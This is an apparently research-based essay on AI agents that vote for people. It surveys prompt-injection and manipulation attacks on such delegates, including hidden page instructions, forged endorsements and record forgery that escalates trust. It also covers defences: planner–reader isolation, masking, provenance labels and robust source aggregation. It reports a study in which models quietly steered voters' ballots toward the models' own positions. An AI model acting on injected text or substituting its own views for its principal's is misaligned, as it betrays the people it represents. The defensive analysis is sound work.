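Here q is the user's request, and d is the untrusted material the agent must read to carry it out. J(q, d) is the decision the agent reaches from them, such as yes or no. The symbol δ (delta) stands for anything an attacker adds, and d ⊕ δ is d with that addition. The equation J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) must hold for every δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. In the paper's example, a submission under review describes itself as the best work in its field according to leading experts.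 This boast does not alter the submission's technical contribution, so the reviewing agent's score should not change.

An irrelevant addition to a source may affect a delegate's vote even if it never mentions the subject of the vote. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), persuasive text on unrelated topics changed what agents did later, although the effect was noisy and not always statistically significant.

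The exact equation suits a program that gives the same answer every time, which language models often do not. If a delegate votes yes in 90% of runs and no in the rest, two runs on identical documents will disagree 18% of the time. It would fail the equation without any attack. A version for such delegates can compare probabilities instead. For every possible vote v and every irrelevant δ,

|Pr[J(q, d ⊕ δ) = v] − Pr[J(q, d) = v]| ≤ ε

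The addition may shift the probability of each vote by at most ε (epsilon), a small number the designer sets in advance. Qu and colleagues give only the exact equation, and this version is adapted from it. With ε at 0.02, irrelevant text could move the delegate's 90% to anything between 88% and 92%. Because δ can be any irrelevant addition, including a hundred leaflets at once, ε limits their combined effect. But ε still has to be very small if many people use the same model. If a million delegates read the same leaflet, a shift of two percentage points moves about 20,000 votes. Checking the limit takes many paired runs, with and without the addition.

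Neither version is enough on its own, because a delegate that votes no on everything satisfies both. A delegate also needs high responsiveness, which is how often it changes its vote when genuine, relevant evidence calls for a change.

Qu and colleagues accept that judgment integrity is hard to formalise and present their definition as an ideal that current systems cannot fully meet. They compare it to formal verification, where researchers define correctness for whole programs even though their methods struggle with large ones. That is a fair answer for a paper-reviewing agent. In politics, however, people also disagree about what a correct reasoner would conclude, and better engineering would not remove that disagreement.

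### Four additions to a housing measure

How someone should vote on housing depends on what that person wants as well as on the facts. One fix is to include the principal's mandate in q. The correct reasoner is then someone who applies that mandate to the true facts, and an addition is irrelevant if it would not change that reasoner's answer. Whether an addition is irrelevant therefore depends on the principal.

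Suppose Measure H would let a city borrow $200 million to build flats with below-market rents, and repay the loan through a property tax that landlords can partly pass on. The renter's mandate favours affordable housing but rejects anything that adds more than $10 a month to her rent, unless the local tenants' union supports it. Her neighbour's mandate rejects all new city debt and names no trusted groups. Both delegates have read a newspaper estimate that the measure would add $13 a month to rents, but nothing about the union's position, so both would vote no. Someone then adds another text to their sources.

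| Added text | Renter's vote | Neighbour's vote |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to vote yes | Stays no | Stays no |
| Praise for the measure and for those who support it | Stays no | Stays no |
| A false claim that the tenants' union supports the measure | Stays no, though a genuine endorsement would make it yes | Stays no, even if the endorsement is genuine |
| A genuine treasurer's estimate of $6 a month | Changes to yes | Stays no |

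The hidden instruction is the simplest case. Only the principal can tell the delegate how to vote, so the delegate should ignore the instruction no matter who wrote it. If the campaign hid the instruction in its own documents, the delegate can reasonably infer that the campaign is probably dishonest about other things too. But an opponent could plant an obvious injection in a comment on the campaign's page to discredit it, so the delegate should not let the discovery affect its vote until it knows who was responsible. It can report the text to its principal in either case.

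The praise contains nothing to check. Rhetoric is harder to deal with when it argues about the mandate, for example by suggesting that the renter never meant her $10 limit to apply in a housing emergency. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the most effective comments were those that reinterpreted the test a question applied. A source has no authority over what the renter meant, so a delegate that finds the limit unclear should ask her. The delegate should also vote the same way whether a leaflet describes an increase as $13 a month, $156 a year or about 43 cents a day.

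The wording of a claim of union support does not show whether the vote may change, because a false endorsement can read the same as a true one, and only a true one should decide the renter's vote. The delegate has to find out whether the union really said it, for instance by looking on the union's own website. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, where invented endorsements preceded his own delegate's changed vote, Hall instead recommends that such systems discount claims about who supports a proposal and concentrate on what it would require. This advice suits a principal like the neighbour but would serve the renter badly. She has asked her delegate to follow a group she trusts, which is a reasonable way to vote on a subject she has no time to study.

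The treasurer's estimate should change the renter's vote if it is genuine, but not if it is forged. Good reasoning alone can't meet the formula's requirement. A perfect forgery leaves the true cost unchanged, so under the formula it is irrelevant and the vote must stay the same, yet a careful person who received the same letter would also have believed it. A delegate can only meet the requirement by authenticating the letter, for example by fetching the estimate from the treasurer's office. Even then, the treasurer may be honestly mistaken. A fairer standard is that a delegate should vote according to what it had good reason to believe after making the checks its mandate calls for.

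A source can give a false impression with genuine figures by leaving others out. For example, a campaign might quote the $6 cost from the cheapest year of the loan and omit the later years. The delegate should then look for the missing years' costs rather than discard the estimate.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Someone could object that these verdicts assume a line between persuasion and manipulation that nobody has managed to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each family has trouble with familiar cases. Nagging and peer pressure, for example, are manipulative but neither hidden nor deceptive. Some philosophers have given up on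 a definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences lie on a continuum with no clear boundary.

AI researchers have the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction as contentious, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that current frameworks cannot reliably draw it for agents. Some definitions contradict each other. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), persuasion between AI agents includes offering a "framing" that the other agent takes into its reasoning. Wang and colleagues count a change of decision as manipulation if framing alone caused it. The same comment about the renter's $10 limit could therefore be persuasion in one study and manipulation in the other.

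Some theories would also be hard for a delegate to apply because they define manipulation by the influencer's state of mind, such as knowing that a reason is bad while presenting it as good. A delegate can see the text and perhaps who published it, but not what the writer believed.

The best reply is that a delegate does not need a general theory, because its principal can decide in advance what should count without defining manipulation. The renter did this when she set a cost limit and named the union. Another principal might accept only official figures, or want personal stories from people on the housing waiting list to carry weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar approach to Anne Barnhill, who suggests that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature of an influence that troubles us and ask whether influence of that sort is acceptable.

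Some evidence suggests that precise rules help. The attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded 59.7% of the time on questions that called for an overall judgment of a long story, counting only successes that passed an independent check for added facts. It succeeded 17.6% of the time on yes-or-no reading questions. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only tentative evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds because an attacker can exploit whatever the question leaves unspecified.

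But rules never settle everything. The renter's $10 limit could apply to the average year or the most expensive one, and a campaign will argue for whichever reading suits it. Rules can also exclude good reasons. A principal who accepts only official figures has no protection when the officials are wrong. And people sometimes change their values for reasons they are later glad of. If the renter read a neighbour's account of being evicted, she might decide her limit was too low.

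For changes of this last kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gives a useful definition of rational persuasion, in which evidence persuades a person only if it withstands that person's own scrutiny. On a question of values, that scrutiny must be the principal's, so the delegate should pass the neighbour's account on to her and leave the limit alone until she changes it.

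### Questions the principal has never considered

The reply fails most clearly where the principal has not formed a view. Suppose the next ballot asks whether the city may lease its groundwater to a neighbouring county. The renter's mandate covers rent, taxes, buses and housing, but nothing that bears on groundwater. The delegate has no rule to apply to the facts, so the people who write about the measure can supply both the facts and the rule. The delegate can then end up with a campaign's view of what matters, even without an attack.

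Elected representatives face this problem too, and the classic argument for letting them use their own judgment is Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. Burke was answering a colleague who thought that voters' instructions should bind their member of parliament. He agreed that constituents' wishes deserve great weight, but held that a representative who gives up his own judgment to follow their opinion betrays them. He argued that legislation is a matter of reason, and asked what sort of reason it is "in which the determination precedes the discussion", with the people who decide perhaps three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

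This criticism applies to a mandate that a principal writes before anyone has argued about groundwater. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' stated wishes a delegate and one who follows his own judgment a trustee, so their use of "delegate" is narrower than the one in "political delegate agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Andrew Rehfeld's view that the usual contrast combines several separate questions, including whose good a representative pursues and whose judgment he relies on. The two roles can mix, so a political delegate agent could pursue only its principal's good and still use its own judgment about the facts.

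Burke's case for trusting a representative's judgment about what is good is much weaker for software. He was defending the conscience of a member of parliament whom voters had chosen and could replace. A language model that has to judge what is good for someone tends to fall back on its own defaults. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 invented American voters and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one condition, the models predicted how each voter would vote. In the other, they estimated how each outcome would affect the voter over time, and a formula converted the estimates into a vote. Each model also voted with no voter in mind.

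On contested policies, the shift to long-term interests moved the votes towards the model's own position. Agreement with that position rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Across the models, it rose from 19% to 62% for voters described as Republicans and fell from 92% to 86% for those described as Democrats. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

One benefit of the trustee approach was that it brought votes closer to the experts' view on questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to limit carbon emissions. But the models' own positions matched the experts' on all of these questions, so the models may have reasoned better or may have just followed their defaults again. The study also cannot show what real people would have wanted, because GPT-4o wrote the voters' biographies. The four models are now old, but the larger ones shifted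 more than the smaller ones, so the results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with scale.

A delegate could also infer its principal's view from what similar people think. Gudiño-Rosero reports that when fewer than 30% of people have given their preferences, adding a model's predictions improves the estimate of what the whole group wants. The estimate can still be poor for particular members, as the uneven errors in the Brazilian experiment showed. That may be acceptable in an opinion survey, but a delegate acts for one of those members.

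The remaining option is to ask the principal, which is the right default but does not fully solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructivist theorists of representation hold that being represented partly shapes what people want. If they are right, the renter may have no view on groundwater until she forms one in response to the delegate's summary. That summary draws on pages written largely by interested parties, so their choice of facts can reach her through it. The delegate can reduce this risk by showing her the main arguments on each side and who made them. If she does not answer, it can abstain, but abstaining also affects the result and would help a campaign that expected her to vote against it.

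## Keeping untrusted text away from planning and action

An attacker may be able to use text on a web page to make the delegate do something unrelated to its task, such as email the mandate to a campaign, without having to win an argument about a ballot measure. The main structural defence is input isolation, in which the part of the system that reads untrusted content cannot plan or act, so an attacker who fools that part gains no access to tools. This defence starts before any model reads the page, because the text a model receives often differs from what a person would see.

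### Showing the model what a person would see

A program called a text extractor usually pulls the words out of a web page's code. Most extractors ignore the styling rules that decide what appears on screen. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested what gets through, using a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Five were hidden in a comment in the page's code, an image's text description, a block hidden by the styling, white text on a white background, and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions included requests to run a command, email configuration files to an outside address, and say that the £52 subscription was free.

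Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, but the ones in the comment and the image description did not. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, and each time the system gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton does not rely on this behavior, because the next page will word its instructions differently. Once a component of Saxton's system has read a page, a program outside the model blocks it from writing, sending or executing anything for the rest of the run.

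Software could instead render the page as a browser does and keep only the visible words. On the council page, this would remove three of the four instructions and leave the visible note. Checking the styling rules is not enough, because there are too many ways to hide text. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several, including text under an image and PDF letters drawn with neither fill nor outline, and argues that a detector must not depend on how the text is hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts that display one character and give the extractor another, so the person and the model read different text. Reading the words from an image of the page handles all of these methods. Comparing those words with the extracted text also shows where someone has hidden text.

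Removing the hidden parts of a page before a model reads it would remove most of the instructions people plant today. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet servers, and confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers never display. When the researchers gave such pages to 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time if the page arrived as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was kept, so the worst choice is to strip a page to plain text without first removing the hidden parts.

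One website had used the same message on 540 pages to tell AI systems to treat the page as the authority on its topic and trust no other source. This is attempted judgment manipulation, and the tactic would suit a political campaign. The survey looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed planted text that makes an argument without using them.

Rendering the page discards image descriptions, which sometimes hold the only readable account of a chart. It also does not remove visible manipulation, such as the section that Hall added to the Disney proposal, so the delegate still needs a safe way to read what remains.

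### A planner that never reads the sources

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner chooses the steps and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes that text, has no tools, and can only return values.

On Measure B, the planner would receive the mandate and the principal's request. It would write a fixed procedure: fetch the measure, the official guide and the first ten search results, ask the reader the same questions about each document, apply the mandate to the answers, and show the principal a draft. It would also set the form of each answer, such as a date, a number within a range or a choice from a list. Ordinary software would discard any answer that did not fit.

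Suppose one of the questions is whether the measure raises taxes, and the reader may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

| Content of the source | What leaves the reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure's text, which repays the bond through a property tax | "Yes" | Correct |
| A hidden order to email the mandate to a consultant | One of the three answers, or nothing | No email, though the answer may be wrong |
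| An estimate that rents would rise by $4 a month, or one of $60 | "Yes" in both cases | Correct, but the difference that decides the vote is gone |
| A campaign's false claim that existing revenue covers the bond | "No" | Well-formed and false |

The restriction completely blocks the control hijack. Even a reader that the attacker fully controls can pass on only one of three words, which is too little to convey an address or a command. The planner's procedure also has no step that sends email.

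The lost nuance is harder to accept, because the renter's vote depends on how much her rent would rise. The planner can recover some of it with a second question that asks for the monthly cost as a number between 0 and 500. But the questions have to be written in advance. If the city would pay for the bus lanes by cutting night buses, and no question covers night buses, that information will never reach the delegate. The answer "unclear" also doesn't distinguish between a source that doesn't mention tax, one that contradicts itself, and one that reports that the tax applies only if a state grant falls through.

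The planner receives the same false "no" whether the reader correctly reports a false claim or follows a hidden instruction to misreport an accurate article. Reading each document in a separate session at least prevents an instruction in one from changing the answers about the others. The effect of a single false answer on the vote then depends on how the delegate combines its sources.

A designer could keep the nuance by giving the reader the mandate and all the sources together and letting it return a vote. This still prevents a control hijack, since the reader can only output a vote, but it doesn't prevent judgment manipulation, because rhetoric in the sources can influence that vote directly. With narrow questions, the vote depends less on the reader's judgment and more on the mandate, but it misses any relevant information the questions don't cover.

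### What masking and compiling cost

Agents that click through a website need to see its pages, so the planner cannot avoid them entirely. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding only the untrusted parts. The agent sees the menus and buttons, but a named placeholder replaces each comment or review. To learn about the hidden text, the agent sends a question to a separate reader, which may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The agent can ask about each element at most five times and offer at most ten options, partly to stop it from spelling out hidden text by repeated guessing.

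On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Nikolić and colleagues also attacked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, succeeding 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the agent's instructions, and never with masking. When they wrongly marked one element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%. On GitLab, a site for software projects, a person had to approve free text before the agent could do tasks that needed it, such as reporting what feature a user had requested.

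Masking also assumes that a website's owner is honest and that only third parties attack. This is reasonable for an official ballot portal, or for a deliberation platform that hosts other people's comments. On a campaign's own website, the owner is the attacker, so a delegate would have to mask the whole page and again ask a reader about everything.

Baya writes its whole program before opening a live page, so its planner never sees one. Chow and colleagues, who built Baya, compared its performance and cost with those of two reactive agents and the masking system. The masking figures come only from GitLab, where Baya completed 92.9% of tasks with the same model.

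| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Reactive, browser and site functions | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Masking | 75.3% | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

The cost of masking looks far higher here than in the study by Nikolić and colleagues, mainly because they compared one agent with and without masking, while Chow and colleagues compared separately built agents. Either way, a few dollars and several minutes would be little to spend on a vote that a principal casts a few times a year.

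More seriously, these results may not apply to delegates. In 616 of 627 runs, no model read any website content while Baya's program ran, because the tasks needed only sorting, filtering and clicking. A delegate mostly interprets prose. Chow and colleagues also had to build a set of trusted functions by hand for every site. That is feasible for the one official site where a delegate casts its vote, but not for every newspaper and campaign page it might read. For those, it would need a general function that fetches a page and passes it to the reader.

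Chow and colleagues concede that reactive agents remain preferable for tasks that require exploration, as political research partly does. Fixing the searches and questions in advance would stop a page from steering later searches or adding an invented criterion to the comparison, as agenda seeding does, but it would also exclude a real consideration that the planner had missed. Baya's designers suggest that an agent in this position should stop, explain the problem to the user and wait for a new request. A delegate could do the same, for example by telling its principal that several sources discuss night buses, which its questions did not cover.

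### Labels that follow the data

Once answers leave the reader, the rest of the system needs to remember where they came from. A provenance label is a tag that records the origin of a piece of data and stays with everything computed from it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use two marks in their examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. A newspaper article carries {U}, the mandate carries {S}, and a note that draws on both carries {U, S}. In general, a result carries every mark that any of its inputs carried:

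label(result) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

Before each tool call, software checks the marks against what the tool accepts. A tool that sends messages to strangers should refuse anything marked S, and a tool that changes the mandate should refuse anything marked U. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES, a 2025 system by Manuel Costa and colleagues, combines the labels of everything in its planner's view, then checks the combined label and the labels of the call's arguments before each call. A planner that has read one leaflet therefore counts as untrusted from then on.

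This is harder to apply to voting. A vote on Measure B depends on the newspaper's estimate, so it is marked U. If the voting tool refuses anything marked U, the delegate can never vote on the basis of evidence. The designer therefore has to add a trust upgrade, a rule that lets untrusted data affect a protected step after a check. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has an optional rule of this kind for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that their influence is limited. That rule makes sense when the danger is a command hidden in the text, but it doesn't suit a delegate, because a single yes or no is what the attacker wants to change.

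Labels also fail if the software loses track of them. Garby and colleagues found two such leaks in CaMeL, a planner-and-reader system that writes its plan as code. In one, a step that does not run reveals a secret. Suppose a program starts with two flags, A and B, both true and neither marked secret. If the mandate opposes new taxes, the program sets A to false. It then sets B to false if A is still true. For a principal who opposes new taxes, that second step does not run, so B stays true and CaMeL never marks it secret. For everyone else, B becomes false. Anyone who sees B can tell whether the principal opposes new taxes, and the label check will let B through.

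The other leak comes from retries. When CaMeL blocks an action that depends on a secret, the block reveals one yes-or-no fact about it. CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover the code that restarts a failed run, so an attacker could repeat the process and extract the whole secret one fact at a time.

Garby and colleagues' answer is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved that it has a property called noninterference, and the Lean proof checker verified the proof. In the notation used earlier for judgment integrity, noninterference requires

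J(q, d) = J(q, d′) for every d and d′

where J is now any result that the program counts as trusted, and d and d′ are any two sets of untrusted sources. The proof covers random models by comparing the probabilities of each result, and sets aside runs that never finish. Judgment integrity asks only that irrelevant additions make no difference, whereas noninterference asks that no untrusted text make any. A delegate that met it in full could learn nothing from what it reads.

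The language therefore includes an explicit command for trust upgrades, "endorse", and an auditor can search a delegate's program for every use of it. A second theorem shows that upgrading a value's trust level does not weaken the protection of secrets, so a delegate could let evidence reach the vote without leaking the mandate. On a benchmark of banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, which halve CaMeL's score when switched on. The proof guarantees that untrusted text can reach the vote only through "endorse", but none of these results show whether a particular upgrade is wise.

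### Several agents and forged origins

A delegate may consist of several agents, such as one each for research, drafting and sending messages. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. They secured each of three agents with CaMeL and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One entry in the applicant database contained an order to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly handled the text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as user instructions and so emailed the data to the outside address.

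Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy splits each message into a channel for instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and a channel for labelled data, which the receiving planner never sees. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the two channels. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, those losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so they seem to be shrinking as models improve.

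All of these agents worked for the same user. On a platform such as Habermolt, agents debate on behalf of different people, so a label attached to another agent's message is no more reliable than the message itself. A delegate should mark everything from someone else's agent as untrusted, whatever labels come with it.

Labels are also useless if an attacker can write them. Agents often receive documents as structured records, with one field for the author and another for the text. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that content in the text field can imitate the end of one record and the start of another. The model may then read a stranger's comment as two comments, the second apparently from a trusted source, even though ordinary software would process it as one. A forum comment on Measure H could thus appear to include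 a statement by the tenants' union, whose support decides the renter's vote.

This attack contains no instruction, so defences against injected instructions mostly miss it. Choi and colleagues ran 108 such attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2. Standard injected instructions almost never worked on this agent, even without added defences, but the forged records succeeded 49.1% of the time. A widely used injection detector flagged none of them. Dividing the agent into a planner and a reader reduced the success rate only to 25.0%, because the reader misread the records and returned the wrong values. CaMeL's normal label tracking did little better, at 23.1%, because a bug dropped the labels when the reader extracted a value. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack.

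A delegate should not rely on any model to work out a document's origin from its text. Software should record the origin when it fetches the page, store it separately from the text, and give the reader model one document at a time. If a model has to see several records together, adding a random code to the field names makes them hard to forge. In separate tests of six models on such records, this cut the attack's success rate from 31–43% to 3% or less.

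### A defence tested on political opinions

Almost all of these results concern shopping, banking and office work. The closest test on political material is by Gudiño and colleagues, who built a defence for models that write a group's consensus statement, where one participant's opinion may be an attack.

Their pipeline has three layers. A detector replaces any opinion it suspects is an attack with a note that the opinion was deleted. Other models then reduce each remaining opinion to a stance (for, against or ambiguous) and a few bullet points of reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the model that writes the statement to list the stances and work out the majority before writing. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its trainers want.

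The detector flagged 99.31% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions, but Gudiño-Rosero reports that it achieved little alone. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the position of the consensus statement changed under attack in 57.9% of cases without a defence and 47.7% with the detector. Structured opinions lowered the rate to 41.6%, and the training lowered it to 20.2%. Since the detector had removed almost every attack, most of the remaining changes must have come from the model's poor handling of the opinions that were left. Untrained models are bad at counting who is for and against. Giving the model a calculator instead of the training lowered the rate to 29.6%.

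The bullet points protect less well than a reader's restricted answers because a model that has read the original opinion writes them as free text, so an attack that escapes the detector can still shape them. Gudiño and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may also lose nuance or contain reasons the participant never gave.

The full pipeline changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. If all of those changes are errors, the defence adds more errors than it prevents unless at least about 28% of groups contain an attacker. At that share, the errors it prevents in attacked groups (57.9% minus 20.2%, or 37.7% of those groups) equal the errors it adds in the others (15% of them). Some of the changes may be corrections, which would lower the threshold.

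Evenly divided groups remain the hardest case even with the defence. Where the group had a clear majority, most of the remaining failures in the February 2026 version of the study made the statement ambiguous rather than reversing it. In the thesis, 27% to 29% of statements against a policy also became ambiguous under attack. Ambiguity is a milder failure than reversal, but it would be enough for an attacker who only wants to block a decision.

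The detector's score is also weak evidence of how well it would catch other attacks. The researchers wrote all the attacks themselves, in ordinary language, from 40 templates, many of which contained explicit instructions for the model to abandon its task. Like other injection detectors, this one isn't designed to flag an opinion that contains lies but no injected instructions.

Input isolation can be specified exactly. If the mandate and the principal's request stay the same, replacing the untrusted content with any other text must never lead to a tool call, question or recipient that the delegate's plan did not already allow. Every value the reader component outputs must also fit its declared type and carry the label of each source it came from.

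## Limiting how far one source or a coordinated group can move the decision

The damage one false answer from the reader component can do depends on how the delegate combines its sources. If the model reads eleven pages together, a hostile page can change how it interprets the other ten. Having the model read each page separately and ordinary code count the answers limits that page to changing one of the eleven answers.

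### Reading each source alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this method isolate-then-aggregate in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and adds them to a model's input before the model answers. A delegate's research works similarly. The paper's system, RobustRAG, fetches the ten best-matching passages and gives them to the model one at a time, each with the same question. The model may answer "I don't know", and the system ignores those answers. Code then combines the remaining answers using a rule that caps each passage's influence.

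For a multiple-choice question, the rule is a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version builds the answer one token at a time. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the separate readings give to each possible next token and normally picks the token with the highest total. A hostile passage can add at most one to any keyword's count or any token's total.

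The system can also read passages in groups of two or three, which gives the model more context for each answer. But this leaves fewer answers to count, and one hostile passage can corrupt the answer from its whole group.

### The guarantee, with eleven sources

Suppose eleven sources estimate how much Measure H, the housing bond, would add to rents. The renter's mandate rules out any increase above $10 a month. Eight estimates are below $10 and three are above, so the delegate concludes that the measure is within her limit.

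An attacker turns a source by making its reading come out the attacker's way, for instance by editing the page or adding a comment to it. Let A be the number of readings for the leading answer and B the number for the runner-up. An attacker who can turn k readings does the most damage by moving all k from the leader to the runner-up. The leading answer survives if

A − k > B + k, or equivalently A − B > 2k

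The leading answer has 8 sources (A) and the runner-up has 3 (B), a lead of 5. If an attacker turns two of the leading answer's sources to the runner-up, the leading answer stays ahead, 6 to 5, but if the attacker turns three, it falls behind, 5 to 6. An attacker who instead adds k new sources for the runner-up doesn't reduce the leader's count, so the leading answer stays ahead if A > B + k, meaning its lead only has to exceed k.

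| Sources attacked | Attacker turns them | Attacker adds them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 3 | 8 to 3 |
| 2 | 6 to 5 | 8 to 5 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 6 |
| 5 | 3 to 8 | 8 to 8 |
| 6 | 2 to 9 | 8 to 9 |

The last column assumes that the delegate reads everything it finds. Most systems read a fixed number of results, so each new page pushes an old one out. In the analysis by Xiang and colleagues, k added passages displace the k lowest-ranked honest ones. With eleven places, three hostile pages could push out three of the eight favourable sources, leaving five favourable and six unfavourable, the same result as if the attacker had turned those three sources. A delegate with a fixed reading list should therefore use the 2k rule for both attacks.

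A delegate sees only the count after any attack, but it can apply the rule to that count too. If the count is 8 to 3 and the attacker changed at most two readings, the same answer would have won by at least 6 to 5 without the attack.

The cap is the same whether the attacker writes a hidden order, a forged table or a clever argument, so it is one of the few guarantees that cover judgment manipulation. It requires that each reading depend only on its own source and give the same result each time it is repeated. Xiang and colleagues meet the second condition by removing randomness from the model's output.

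The same idea works for numbers, where a yes-or-no count would discard the difference between $4 and $60. Suppose the eleven estimates, in dollars a month, are 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 60. The median is 7. An attacker who corrupts two sources can raise it to at most 9, still within the renter's limit, while one who corrupts three can raise it to 12. An average would not give this protection, because a single extreme figure could move it by any amount.

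### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly whatever the attacker writes. On multiple-choice questions from a news quiz, RobustRAG with the small model Mistral-7B got 81% right without an attack. Its certified accuracy was 71% against one added passage in ten, above 50% against three added passages, and 59% against one altered passage. Certified accuracy was lower for short free-text answers, at 38% for one added passage and 28% for one altered passage using keywords, and the guarantee no longer held when half of the passages were hostile.

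Certified accuracy is a lower bound. Under two known attacks, the keyword version still answered 72% of the short questions correctly, because real attackers do not find the worst possible text. The models were small by current standards, and a better model would probably extract more correct answers from honest sources, giving those answers a larger lead.

Reducing each source to keywords loses detail. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) keeps the documents whole. It also reads each document alone, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software picks the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, and the main model answers from that set. If two sets are equally large, the software picks the one with higher-ranked search results.

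The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini on news questions with ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction in the attacked runs.

| Defence | No attack | Attack in top result | Attack in last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The difference was larger for short biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and RobustRAG 61.

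ReliabilityRAG also has a proof that, if at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, the chance that one gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof requires a contradiction checker that rarely makes mistakes. With eight honest documents, the checker must find a false contradiction between two of them less than about 6% of the time. The checker that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one, so the proof may not apply to the system as built. In practice, the system tolerated a poor checker fairly well. With Mistral-7B and ten documents, accuracy under attack stayed above 50% even when the researchers gave each verdict a 50% chance of being reversed. With fifty documents, it fell to 42% when the attack was in the top result.

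For a delegate, the harder condition to meet is that honest documents agree. A newspaper and a housing institute can honestly disagree about whether Measure H would raise rents by $4 or $60 a month. ReliabilityRAG would treat their disagreement as a contradiction and drop one side before the model wrote its answer.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects texts by comparing their meanings, without asking the model about every source. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The software forms every possible group of three from eight texts, finds the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups, and gives the model a blend of the texts in the group at the cluster's centre. This took about 6 seconds per question, against 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. On one set of questions with a fifth of the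 texts poisoned, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time, against 9% with RobustRAG and 46% with no defence. But on questions that require combining several documents, its accuracy under attack was 37%, against 56% for RobustRAG.

PRA-RAG's guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no hostile text. Eight texts form 56 groups of three. One hostile text leaves 35 clean groups, which is more than half, but two leave only 20. The guarantee limits how far the blended embedding can shift, but does not directly limit how far the answer can change. Tan and colleagues report limits of about 48 to 134 degrees under attack, where 90 degrees means no measured similarity. A much smaller shift could separate "rents will rise" from "rents will not rise".

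All of these caps also limit honest sources. If no two sources can flip the decision, two reporters who discover that the treasurer made an error cannot flip it either. A delegate that relied only on counting sources would be more secure but less responsive to such findings. It should therefore check the original records when a dissent is well documented, even if the dissent is outnumbered.

### Sock puppets

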